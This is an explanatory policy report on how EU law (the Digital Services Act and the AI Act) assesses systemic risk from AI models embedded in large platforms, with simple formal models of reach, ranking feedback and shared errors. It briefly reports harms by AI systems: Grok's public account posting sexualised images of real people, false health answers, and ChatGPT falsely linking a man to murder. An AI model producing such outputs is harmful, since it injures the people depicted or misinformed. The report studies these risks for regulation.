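# Assessing systemic risk when a general-purpose AI model runs inside a very large online platform

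## Background: what it means for a model to run inside a very large platform

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are examples. At first, people mostly used such models through separate websites or apps that they chose to open. Since late 2023, the owners of the largest social networks and search engines have also put them inside services that people were already using for something else. Meta AI is available in WhatsApp and Instagram, Gemini writes answers in Google Search, and Grok replies to posts on X. An embedded model is one that users encounter as part of a platform, or that helps to run the platform, rather than as a separate product.

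Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, an online platform is a service, such as Facebook, YouTube or X, that stores what its users give it and spreads it to the public at their request. Search engines form a separate legal class, though the largest of them have nearly the same duties. What a user sees on either depends on a recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the items on the screen. The definition in the Council of the EU's text of the Act covers both social network feeds and the items a platform puts forward in answer to a user's search. Reach is the number of people who see a feature or piece of content, or the number of times it is viewed. On a large platform, the recommender strongly affects reach, and the same post can get forty views or four million.

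A risk is systemic when it threatens a society or a system as a whole rather than scattered individuals. For example, if an assistant gives the wrong closing time for polling stations during a developer's test, that is one error among thousands in a log. If the same assistant runs in a messaging app and a few million people ask it on election day, the same error could change turnout. The risk depends partly on where the model runs, so an assessment of the model alone misses part of it.

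### Three ways of embedding a model

The most visible kind of embedded model is an assistant that answers users. According to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features*, users open Meta AI through a blue circle icon in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger, and can call it into a WhatsApp group chat by typing "@MetaAI". The European version launched with text only, without the image tools available to Americans, so the same product name covered different functions in different regions. Google's equivalents are AI Overviews, generated summaries in the search results, and AI Mode, a conversational form of search. Google had merged the two into one search experience by July 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

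An assistant causes harm through many separate conversations that leave no public trace. Usually nobody else sees a bad answer, so no other user can correct or report it. The mistakes are also correlated because they come from the same model. If ten thousand people ask it about a drug interaction, many of them may get the same wrong answer, whereas ten thousand different doctors would make different mistakes.

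The second kind is a generator, which makes text, images or video for users to post. *Embedded GenAI on Social Media* (Leerssen, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Imagine, which let people on Instagram and Facebook create images from the text of their posts. A newer example is Gemini Omni Flash, a video model that Google made available inside YouTube Shorts in May 2026 (Pichai, *I/O 2026*, 2026).

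A generator often harms people who never used it, such as the woman in an altered photograph or the voters who see a faked speech. Much also depends on whether a user posts the output, whether moderation misses or allows it, and whether the recommender shows it to people. Each of these steps can stop a harmful image or spread it, and testing the generator alone covers none of them. The user's choice to post also matters for liability. EU law shields platforms from liability for what users upload until the platforms know it is illegal, and Leerssen thought this shield could still cover most Imagine pictures because a person makes the final decision to publish.

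A model can also rank the feed, as on X, which now orders posts with a recommender based on Grok. A ranker writes nothing itself, and every post it places may be lawful, written by a human and harmless when read alone. The risk lies in the overall pattern of which opinions become prominent, how often a depressed teenager sees posts about self-harm and how long people stay, so a tester can't find it in any single output. Users don't opt in, since everyone who opens the feed gets a ranking of some kind, although the Act obliges very large platforms to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling. Changes to ranking can alter behaviour substantially without anyone noticing a new feature. PYMNTS's *Meta Pours Billions Into AI While Reality Labs Bleeds Cash* reported that better ranking systems had added 5% to the time people spent on Facebook and 6% on Instagram. Users also react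 to what the ranker shows them, and the system learns from those reactions, creating a feedback loop that makes the ranker's effect hard to work out from the ranker alone.

A single product can have more than one of these roles. When a user asks Meta AI to find Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook, the assistant also acts as a recommender because it chooses what the user sees. Grok on X is the most complicated case. *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) describes a private chatbot in a tab, whose output users can post directly, and a public account, @grok, which answers anyone who tags it. The public account is both an assistant and a generator because its answers are themselves posts. Nobody reviews an answer and decides to publish it, so the human step that Leerssen's liability argument relied on is missing. The sexualised images of real people that spread on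 X in January 2026 were posted through that account. Grok also has a part in ranking the feed, so it has all three roles on one service. Assessing whether Grok is safe on X therefore involves several questions, and evidence about the chatbot may be of little use for the feed.

### How many people use them

Meta counted an average of 3.64 billion daily users across Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Meta (2026) told investors that Instagram alone had reached 2 billion daily users by July. PYMNTS reported that the Meta AI assistant had more than 1 billion monthly users in mid-2025. In May 2026, Pichai reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for Google's AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode. In June, more than 140 million people used Ask YouTube, which answers questions about a video.

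The EU numbers are smaller, but they are the ones that trigger legal duties. The table shows the figures from the European Commission's list of supervised services, last updated on 6 November 2026, alongside the models embedded in each service.

| Service | Embedded model | Monthly users of the service in the EU (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Ask YouTube, Gemini Omni Flash | 416.6 |
| Google Search | AI Overviews, AI Mode | 364 |
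| Facebook | Meta AI | 259 |
| Instagram | Meta AI | 259 |
| X | Grok (chatbot, public account, ranker) | 115.1 |
| WhatsApp (Channels only) | Meta AI | 51.7 |

The companies report these figures themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the counting method. The figures count people who use the service and don't show how many of them use the model inside it. The WhatsApp figure covers only Channels, a broadcasting feature. The US broadcaster WKZO reported that the designation does not affect private messaging, where many people would talk to an assistant.

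ChatGPT has a similar problem, although it is a separate product rather than part of someone else's platform. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine in August 2026 because its search function had 159.1 million EU users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users. Calculating the prevalence of a harm, meaning the share of outputs, viewings or users in which it occurs, requires a total to divide by. For most embedded models, that total is not public.

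### The risk cycle of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for systemic risks every year, and much of the public evidence about embedded models in Europe exists because of it.

The cycle starts when the Commission designates a service, which qualifies if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Someone who has only scrolled past content on a platform counts as a user. The Commission normally relies on the company's own figures, but it can use other information and can designate a service whose owner has reported nothing. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gave those three services until January 2027. A service that stays under the threshold for a full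 year loses its designation, as the adult site Stripchat did in 2025.

Next comes the risk assessment, under Article 34. By the end of the four months, and at least once a year from then on, the company must identify and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service and its "related systems, including algorithmic systems". It has to weigh how severe and how probable each risk is, and to consider how its recommender, its moderation, its advertising and its handling of data affect the result. The Act names four categories of risk:

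- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, among them privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* rightly calls these topics broad and ambiguous. Their breadth lets regulators include harms that nobody had in mind in 2022, when chatbots were hardly a concern for platform law. But Article 34 sets no unit of measurement and no level above which a risk is too high. Two companies with the same feature could measure different things, reach opposite conclusions, and both plausibly argue that they complied.

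Article 34 also requires a company to assess risks before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on them. This ad hoc risk assessment is the only point in the cycle where the law requires evidence before release. The Act does not define "critical impact", so the company first decides whether its new assistant or image tool needs an assessment, and regulators can dispute that decision later. The European Commission is investigating, among other matters, whether X carried out and submitted such an assessment before deploying Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

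Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it has found. The Act's examples include changing the service's design or how moderation works, testing and adapting algorithms, and marking realistic generated images, audio or video so that people can tell they are artificial.

Once a year an independent auditor, paid by the company, checks the company's compliance (Article 37). The auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous twelve months. The audit ends in an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" comes with recommendations, and the company has a month to set out how it will implement them or explain why it will do something else. Because the audit assesses whether the company met its obligations, an auditor can find that a platform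 followed a sound procedure for assessing its chatbot without measuring how often the chatbot does harm.

Article 40 lets researchers outside the company use a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, can approve them as "vetted researchers" and require the platform to give them the data. The platform has fifteen days to ask for changes to the request, on the ground that it does not have the data or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. The Act sets a lighter procedure for data that anyone can see on the platform. Regulators can also make a platform explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them.

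The last step is publication. Under Article 42, a company must publish its risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit report within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential or sensitive passages, but regulators get the full version. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on audit reports, companies must send ad hoc assessments to regulators as soon as they are complete, but only have to publish once a year. A feature can therefore be live for many months before the public can read the assessment that the company should have completed before launch.

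The European Board for Digital Services, which brings the national regulators together, must also publish a yearly overview of the main risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) found the first overview to be largely a descriptive compilation.

Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of their global annual turnover, according to AlgeriaTech's summary. By November 2026, the Commission's list showed fines of €120 million for X, €200 million for the shopping site Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. X was fined in December 2025, the month before the Grok investigation opened.

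A second EU law, the AI Act, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks from those models. It defines systemic risk differently, and there is dispute over how the two laws apply together when a model runs inside a platform.

### What can be known before release

The ad hoc assessment rests on the assumption that a company can learn enough about a feature before release to judge its effect on a whole population. That is plausible for some faults. For example, a tester will find out in an afternoon if an image tool digitally undresses people in one request out of twenty.

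Rarer faults are harder to find by testing. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in a million times, a test with 100,000 prompts drawn from ordinary use would miss the fault about nine times out of ten. If the same assistant gave one answer a month to each of 2.5 billion people, the monthly audience of AI Overviews, about 2,500 people would get a dangerous answer every month. This calculation assumes that users' behavior is fixed. It leaves out people who learn to misuse a tool by copying each other, and rankers whose effects depend on how millions of people respond to them. A larger test of the model would not necessarily detect these problems.

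Waiting for evidence from the population means exposing the people who supply it to the harm. The evidence may also arrive too late to undo that harm, or never arrive if the platform does not share its data. Which risks of an embedded model can a company, a regulator or an outside researcher establish before release, and which appear only afterwards, among the people who use it?

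## Legal analysis: which definitions of systemic risk cover the combination

Whether anyone can find a systemic risk before release depends on what counts as one. The term comes from finance. Two EU laws apply to a model inside a large platform, and they characterise systemic risk differently.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the history of systemic risk in finance. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, is the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system" as opposed to breakdowns in its parts. It came out of work on the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of one local bank set off failures elsewhere. After the 2008 crash, Schwarcz put more emphasis on how a single event starts a series of losses that spreads from one institution or market to the next. On either definition, a loss isn't systemic just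 because it is large. A bank's loss of a billion euros becomes systemic if the bank then can't repay other banks and they fail too.

A model inside a platform seldom does damage by causing the platform or its competitors to fail. If a search engine tells thousands of people the wrong dose of a medicine, the search engine and its competitors carry on working. A law meant to cover such harm needs a definition of systemic risk that isn't limited to such failures.

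### The open list and the definition

The Digital Services Act does not define systemic risk. Its Article 34 lists four categories of risk that a company must assess, and Hacker and colleagues read the list as open-ended. The AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65). The two laws differ on almost every element in a comparison by CMPF, a research centre on media freedom at the European University Institute.

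| Element | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" |
| Source of the risk | The design, functioning or use of the service and its related systems | The high-impact capabilities of the model |
| Harm | Illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; health, minors and gender-based violence | A significant impact on the EU market, through reach or through effects on health, safety, security, rights or society |
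| Spread | Among the users of the service | "At scale across the value chain", into products built on the model |

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model by decision. Hacker and colleagues argue that capability alone shouldn't be enough, and that a model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it.

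A model's FLOP count is fixed once training ends, so it is the same whether the developer sells the model to forty hospitals or offers it to two billion people. A small model that a platform shows to all its users could therefore stay below the AI Act's compute threshold and avoid the Act's heavier duties. The Digital Services Act's threshold is based on the number of users, regardless of what the model can do.

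The hardest words in Article 3(65) are the requirement that a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the models. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

- Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can already help with disinformation or cyber attacks.
- The most advanced models make the risk markedly greater. Help with biological weapons would qualify if a frontier model gives an attacker much more of it than an older model does. A risk that is equally high in old and new models would not.
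- The risk comes from something the most advanced models can do, even if lesser models can do it too, such as writing text. Nearly every harm would qualify, false answers included.

They would prefer the last of these but conclude that the comparison of risk levels prevails. In its guidelines, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act, treats high-impact capabilities as more than ordinary text or image generation, and the Act itself ties them to benchmarks and compute. The Act's general definition of risk also supports the comparison. Article 3(2), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so risk comes in degrees.

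The text probably does limit systemic risk to risks from the most advanced models, but this has odd results. When a better model comes out, the older one drops out of that group, and its risks can stop being systemic even though it still runs in the same product for the same audience. The risks of software that digitally undresses people may also fall outside the definition, because image models well short of the frontier can do this.

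The AI Act's requirement of an impact on the EU market is also a problem. If it means economic damage, it is hard to apply to a false story about a candidate. Hacker and colleagues prefer to treat the market as a creation of law that includes fundamental rights, so that a mass violation of rights also affects the market. This is a generous reading, and they would rather delete the requirement. The Digital Services Act rests on the same treaty article and has no such requirement.

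In practice, much depends on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation overlaps much with what platforms already assess. Public health and fundamental rights appear elsewhere in the Code, among the broad types of risk a developer should consider. The Code also mentions a model's tendencies to discriminate or to hallucinate, meaning to state falsehoods as fact. Hacker and colleagues doubt that developers will give these concerns much attention when the Code specifies four other risks.

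### A framework for the combination

Their own framework drops the link to advanced models and uses four criteria drawn from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. Scale is how much of a system the harm affects. Collective harm is damage beyond the sum of what individuals suffer, such as the public losing trust in every source of news. Irreversibility covers harms that nobody can undo. Complexity means that a system's parts are so closely connected that a failure spreads in ways nobody can fully predict. This criterion covers the chain of failing banks. None of the four criteria is quantified, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same feature.

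Hacker and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk arises:

- **Single model:** one widely used model carries the same bias into hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
- **Multiple models:** models that developers trained on similar data fail together, for instance by making the same trades in a falling market.
- **Model-platform integration:** a model inside a large platform creates feedback loops, or the platform spreads its harmful output. They call Grok's sexualised images on X "a nearly perfect example".
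- **Model-institution integration:** a model inside a police force, bank or government agency builds old biases into official decisions.

Risk in real products arises on more than one level. When Google Search gives false answers, a single widely used model has failed, but the harm also depends on the page design, which puts those answers above the links.

One proposal for model-platform integration is a "reciprocal risk analysis". An assessor reassesses the platform's risks with the model in place, then the model's risks given the platform's audience and distribution, and finally looks for risks that arise only from the combination. The proposal's example is bias. A developer who looked at the model alone might diversify the training data and filter the outputs. On a platform, someone also has to check whether the recommender concentrates biased outputs on vulnerable people, and correct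 that even if engagement falls.

This is a sensible list of things to examine, but it lacks a method for the last and hardest step. It also requires one assessor to see both the model and the platform, and a developer that licenses its model to someone else's platform usually has no access to the recommender's data.

### One case: wrong health answers in a search engine

A search engine might show a generated summary above its links. If Europeans read 50 million of its summaries about medicines each month, and one in ten thousand is dangerously wrong, they would read 5,000 dangerous summaries a month.

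This case is straightforward under the Digital Services Act. If the search engine is a designated service, the company must assess the risks from its algorithmic systems, including risks to public health, regardless of how advanced the model is.

The AI Act is much harder to apply. Its definition of systemic risk includes health, so the effect is easy enough to argue. Spread "across the value chain" is less clear when one company puts its own model into its own search engine and the errors go straight to users. The main obstacle is that the risk must be specific to more capable models, which tend to hallucinate less. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Chelli and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both very old models by now. If risk is probability times severity, each of GPT-4's errors would have to do about 38% more harm for the risk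 to stay the same, and more than that for the risk to be specific to the better model. This is possible, since people may be more willing to act on a fluent answer with plausible sources, but Hacker and colleagues consider it "a narrow road" at best.

The paper's discussion of discrimination allows another route into the definition. It describes the evidence on whether larger models are more biased as mixed, but still counts large-scale discrimination as systemic under the AI Act, partly because companies use the most advanced models more widely and people trust them more. Both points also apply to health answers. If the argument holds, wide use can make a risk specific to advanced models, and the definition again covers many harms of embedded models. Otherwise, discrimination may well fall outside the definition along with hallucinations. The paper doesn't resolve whether the argument holds,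 which matters a good deal for any model whose reach comes from a platform.

Hacker and colleagues apply the four criteria and conclude that hallucinations generally count as systemic risks, but that isolated ones don't, however grave. ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder, which was a serious harm to him but not a systemic one if such cases stay exceptional. The health summaries fit the scale criterion well if they are common enough, and an injury from a wrong dose may be permanent. Other websites may copy the advice, which adds some complexity. The summaries fit the collective harm criterion poorly unless people also begin to distrust correct medical information.

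| Test | Are the health answers a systemic risk? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Probably not | One failure has to set off others |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, the company must assess them | Public health is on the list |
| AI Act | Doubtful | Whether the risk is greater in the most advanced models |
| Four criteria | Yes, if they are common | Prevalence, and effects on trust |

When a platform licenses its model from another developer, the platform must assess the health answers but may be unable to retrain the model. The developer could retrain it, but may have no duty to examine those answers.

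### When compliance with one law counts for the other

Recital 118, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, addresses this overlap. A model embedded in a designated platform already falls under the Digital Services Act's risk framework, so the corresponding duties of the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover "emerge and are identified in such models".

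This works tolerably well for health answers, because the platform has to assess them anyway. It works less well for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because specialists have to test the model directly to find that out, and a platform's yearly review of its effects on users and elections is unlikely to include such tests. The exception ought to apply here, but somebody must first identify the risk, and a developer that can presume it has complied has less reason to look for it. Hacker and colleagues think the presumption can hold only if the platform's assessment includes the reciprocal analysis they propose. A developer would also be unwise to rely too heavily on the presumption, since recitals guide how a law is read, but *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, points out that they do not bind on their own.

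In July 2026 the EU changed who enforces the AI Act in these cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems that "constitute or that are integrated into" a designated platform or search engine. This has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026). The Commission already had sole charge of general-purpose models and supervises the largest platforms, so the model, the product built on it and the platform now have the same supervisor. The new competence covers companies that provide these systems, but a separate company that only uses one stays under national authorities.

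The Omnibus did not change the definition in Article 3(65). Its recital 32 makes the platform's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing an embedded system, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The evidence available before release will therefore come mostly from the platform. Under the same recital, officials may use information from enforcing one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which reduces the benefit of having one supervisor. If platform records showed that a model's health answers were hurting people, the Commission might need the company's consent to use those records against it under the AI Act.

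The Omnibus also contains a ban that applies whether or not the harm is systemic. Companies may not put on the EU market a system that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. A company can test for this before release.

Official guidance on the overlap is late. *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to issue guidelines around the third quarter of 2026. *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (European Commission, 2026) confirmed in January that the AI Office was drafting guidance on applying the Act alongside other EU laws, but it does not appear to have been published by early December. The Commission's *Report on application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065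 (DSA)* (2025) calls the Digital Services Act "highly complementary" to other EU laws, whereas *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (Burges Salmon, 2026) warns that the DSA's duties "do not map neatly" onto the AI Act. The evidence from the health answers supports the law firm's view more than the Commission's.

### ChatGPT, where the model is the service

Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated a very large online search engine, on 31 August 2026. Until then, the category had included only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. ChatGPT has no older platform around the model to assess separately. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and searches the web to do so, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1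 million users* (2026).

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued similarly in February, in *Between search and platform*. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. ChatGPT with web access easily fits this definition. They argue that ChatGPT should also count as a search engine without web access, when it answers from what it learned in training, because it meets the same need for information. This is harder to reconcile with the Act's text, since ChatGPT doesn't search any websites in that case, and the Act's rule for counting a search engine's users refers to indexed information.

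A single ChatGPT conversation can use both the search function and the chat function. The software determines when to search, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% for the share of queries that trigger a search. Someone who asks about a drug interaction twice could get one answer from the search function and the other from the model alone. The designation is based on the search function, but Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would include it in OpenAI's risk assessment.

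If the chat function is excluded, more than half of ChatGPT's answers could fall outside the duty to assess, even though they come from the same product. If it is included, the presumption in recital 118 could extend to all of ChatGPT, including the weapons and hacking risks listed in the Code of Practice, which a law for search engines is poorly suited to assess.

It is also unclear when a change of model requires an ad hoc risk assessment. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) notes that generative AI services change quickly through model updates, and that companies have little guidance on assessing them. Replacing the model behind a text box can change every answer overnight, yet it is harder to recognise as a new function than adding a button.

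### Is "systemic" too vague to assess?

Many legal scholars think the term "systemic risk" is too vague for the role both laws give it, and Hacker and colleagues collect their criticisms. Griffin argues that turning such broad values into concrete measures involves political choices and a struggle over who makes them. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario argue that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can model the same risk in incompatible ways, and that neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between the models. Palumbo worries about how much discretion the laws grant and who receives it, whereas financial regulators work with clearer mandates and indicators.

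Article 34's open list of risks is usually defended as flexible. The comparison with the AI Act supports this defence, since the AI Act defines systemic risk more exactly but is harder to apply to false health answers. But the critics are right about thresholds. Article 34 is clear enough to establish that health answers belong in a search engine's assessment, but it gives no way to work out how many wrong ones are too many.

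The "systemic" harm from wrong health answers is largely a collection of individual harms: 5,000 wrong doses are 5,000 separate injuries or near misses. Wrong answers about elections can cause a harm larger than the sum of the individual ones. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong closing time for polling stations and 2,000 people miss the vote. Each of them has lost one vote, which is a small harm. But if the margin was 1,500 and nearly all of them supported the loser, the whole country has the wrong government, and no individual complaint would contain a harm of that size.

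Even when the total is only the sum of individual cases, it can be impossible to see from any one of them. A patient who gets a wrong dose from a search engine and the doctor who treats them know about only one wrong answer. Somebody has to count across the population to find the other 4,999.

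## Formal models: how reach, feedback and shared errors turn small faults into large harms

The figure of 5,000 dangerous health summaries came from multiplying an error rate by a number of readers. That calculation treats both numbers as fixed, but on a platform both soon change. A recommender can multiply the number of readers, one model can give all of them the same wrong answer, and people change their behaviour once a feature is live, which changes how often it fails. Simple mathematics can describe each of these effects. The worked examples use illustrative numbers that don't describe any real platform.

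### Reach

If an assistant gets a billion prompts a day and gives one dangerous answer per million, it can be expected to give 1,000 dangerous answers a day, or 365,000 a year. If the failures are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the average) of only about 32, so it would be between 900 and 1,100 on nearly every day.

Reach doesn't change any one person's risk. Someone who sends ten prompts a day can expect a dangerous answer about once in 270 years, whether the assistant has a thousand users or a billion. That risk is negligible for each user, but on a very large platform the health service has to deal with the fault every day.

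A company with a larger audience also needs to do more testing. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, if a test of *n* prompts finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a million clean prompts, there could therefore still be as many as about 3,000 dangerous answers a day. To show that there would be at most one a day, the company would need three billion clean prompts, equal to three days of the platform's entire traffic, and some way of checking every answer. Testers can find failures much faster by deliberately looking for them, but this doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter them.

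The harm from a generator also depends on how many people view its output. Suppose 1,000 harmful images get past moderation, and the recommender gives 999 of them forty views each and the last one a million. That last image accounts for 96% of the views and almost all of the harm, but an assessor who examined 50 of the images at random would have a 95% chance of missing it.

### Feedback in the ranking

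Recommenders learn from engagement, meaning clicks, replies and time spent watching. Suppose angry posts about a minority make up 1% of what users see, and each view of these posts draws 20% more engagement than a view of anything else. At every update, the ranker divides exposure in proportion to the engagement each type of post has just received.

The effect is easiest to calculate using odds, which are the share of angry posts divided by the share of all other posts. The odds start at 1 to 99, and every update multiplies them by 1.2. Twenty updates multiply them by about 38, so the odds become 38 to 99 and angry posts make up 28% of the feed.

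| Ranking updates | Share with a 5% engagement advantage | Share with a 20% engagement advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.05% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 28% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 71% |
| 40 | 6.6% | 94% |

After one update the share has risen by a fifth of a percentage point, which a company could easily dismiss as noise. Much of the research also misses how small changes build up over repeated updates. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested recommenders offline without considering model updates. The result also depends heavily on the size of the advantage, so a company that estimated it at 5% when it was really 20% would expect a share of 2.6% after twenty updates and get 28%.

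The bottom right figure is absurd for any real feed, because the calculation leaves out everything that slows such growth. It has no saturation, although the tenth angry post in a row probably draws less extra engagement than the first. It also leaves out moderators who remove posts and users who get tired and close the app. The calculation shows how fast a small advantage compounds if nothing intervenes. Experiments on live platforms are needed to measure how strongly real feeds shift what people see and do.

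But the calculation also leaves out how creators respond, which pushes the other way. They notice which posts do well and make more of them, and an embedded generator worsens this by letting them do so with almost no effort. If the supply of angry posts grows 10% faster than the supply of other posts at each update, and exposure grows with it, the odds rise by a factor of 1.32 instead of 1.2. The share after twenty updates is then 72%. A test of the ranker on last year's posts would not capture the extra supply.

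The literature review mentions a study in which recommenders learned from AI-generated content and a feedback loop amplified source bias, a tendency to favour items from one source over another. If a ranker places machine-written posts slightly higher, users see and click on more of them, and the next version of the ranker learns from those clicks.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) examines recommenders that use generative AI to choose items, producing a code for the next item much as a language model produces the next word. The paper compares generative with traditional recommenders in a simulation whose users are language-model agents with personas and memories. It measures how varied the users' feeds are and how far the recommender's internal codes concentrate on a few values. The second measurement could give early warning, since the codes might narrow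 before anyone notices a change in the feed. The paper also describes an earlier simulation in which repeated retraining made a standard recommender, LightGCN, favour popular items more and more. These simulations show that the feedback loop can occur, but its rate depends on how closely the artificial users resemble people.

### Errors that everyone gets at once

Suppose a million people each ask a question, and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, as they roughly would be with a million separate advisers, about 10,000 people get a wrong answer, plus or minus 100 (one standard deviation). Now suppose they all ask one model the same question and it gives everyone the same answer. There is a 99% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all million do.

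The average is 10,000 wrong answers in both cases, so a test that reports only average accuracy gives the same result for both. But if 50,000 wrong answers about polling stations were enough to change an election result, the shared error would change it one time in a hundred, while independent errors would essentially never do so.

Real assistants fall between these extremes, because their answers vary with the wording of the question, the user's history and some built-in randomness. For *n* users with error rate *p*, the variance of the number of wrong answers (the square of the standard deviation) is

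*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two users' errors, 0 if they are independent and 1 if everyone shares them. With a million users, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 100 to almost 10,000. Mixing in some randomness therefore removes much less of the danger than one might expect.

Fully shared errors are easier to find, because a tester needs to ask each question only once. If an assistant gets ten of the thousand most important election questions wrong for everybody, a tester who asks all thousand will find all ten. But it is hard to know before the election which thousand questions will matter.

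Algorithmic monoculture is when many decisions depend on one algorithm, and most of the theory about it comes from hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can make worse hires overall when they all rank applicants with the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. After the first firm hires the top applicant, the second has to choose from the rest of the same list, with the same mistakes. An independent ranking would give the second firm a new chance to find a good applicant.

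More recent work gives less reason for concern. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against a quick analogy with agriculture, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. They doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, in which every employer turns down the same person. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow their own interests and use shared advice. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to total welfare in markets of that kind, but it does not settle the question for other models of monoculture.

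These results carry over poorly to wrong answers on a platform. When an algorithm unfairly rejects one applicant, another usually gets the job, which offsets part of the loss. There is no such offsetting gain when a million people are told the wrong dose of a medicine. Results about total welfare in a hiring market also don't address harms that begin only above a threshold, such as the 50,000 wrong answers in the election.

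### When release changes the data

A company normally tests a model on data it already has, but releasing the model can change the data it is later used on. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that predicts a customer will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that a prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a forecast of heavy traffic leads drivers to take another road.

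In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution *D*, a description of how often each kind of case occurs. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with *D*(θ), where θ stands for the settings of the model that the company has released. Loss is a number for how badly the model does on one case. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own release produces:

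PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*Z*; θ), with the cases *Z* coming from *D*(θ).

A test on old data instead measures the new model's average loss on *D*(θ_old), the data from when the old model was running. The difference between this average and the actual risk is the test's error.

The main example is a biased coin, but the same mathematics applies to a video feed. A feed might serve two equally large groups of users, with 70% of group A and 30% of group B watching a betting video when it is offered. The old ranker does not distinguish between the groups and predicts 50% for everyone. The new one predicts 50% plus θ for group A and 50% minus θ for group B. Because the feed promotes videos that users are predicted to watch, the new ranker also changes their habits, and the true rate rises by a quarter of θ in group A and falls by the same amount in group B.

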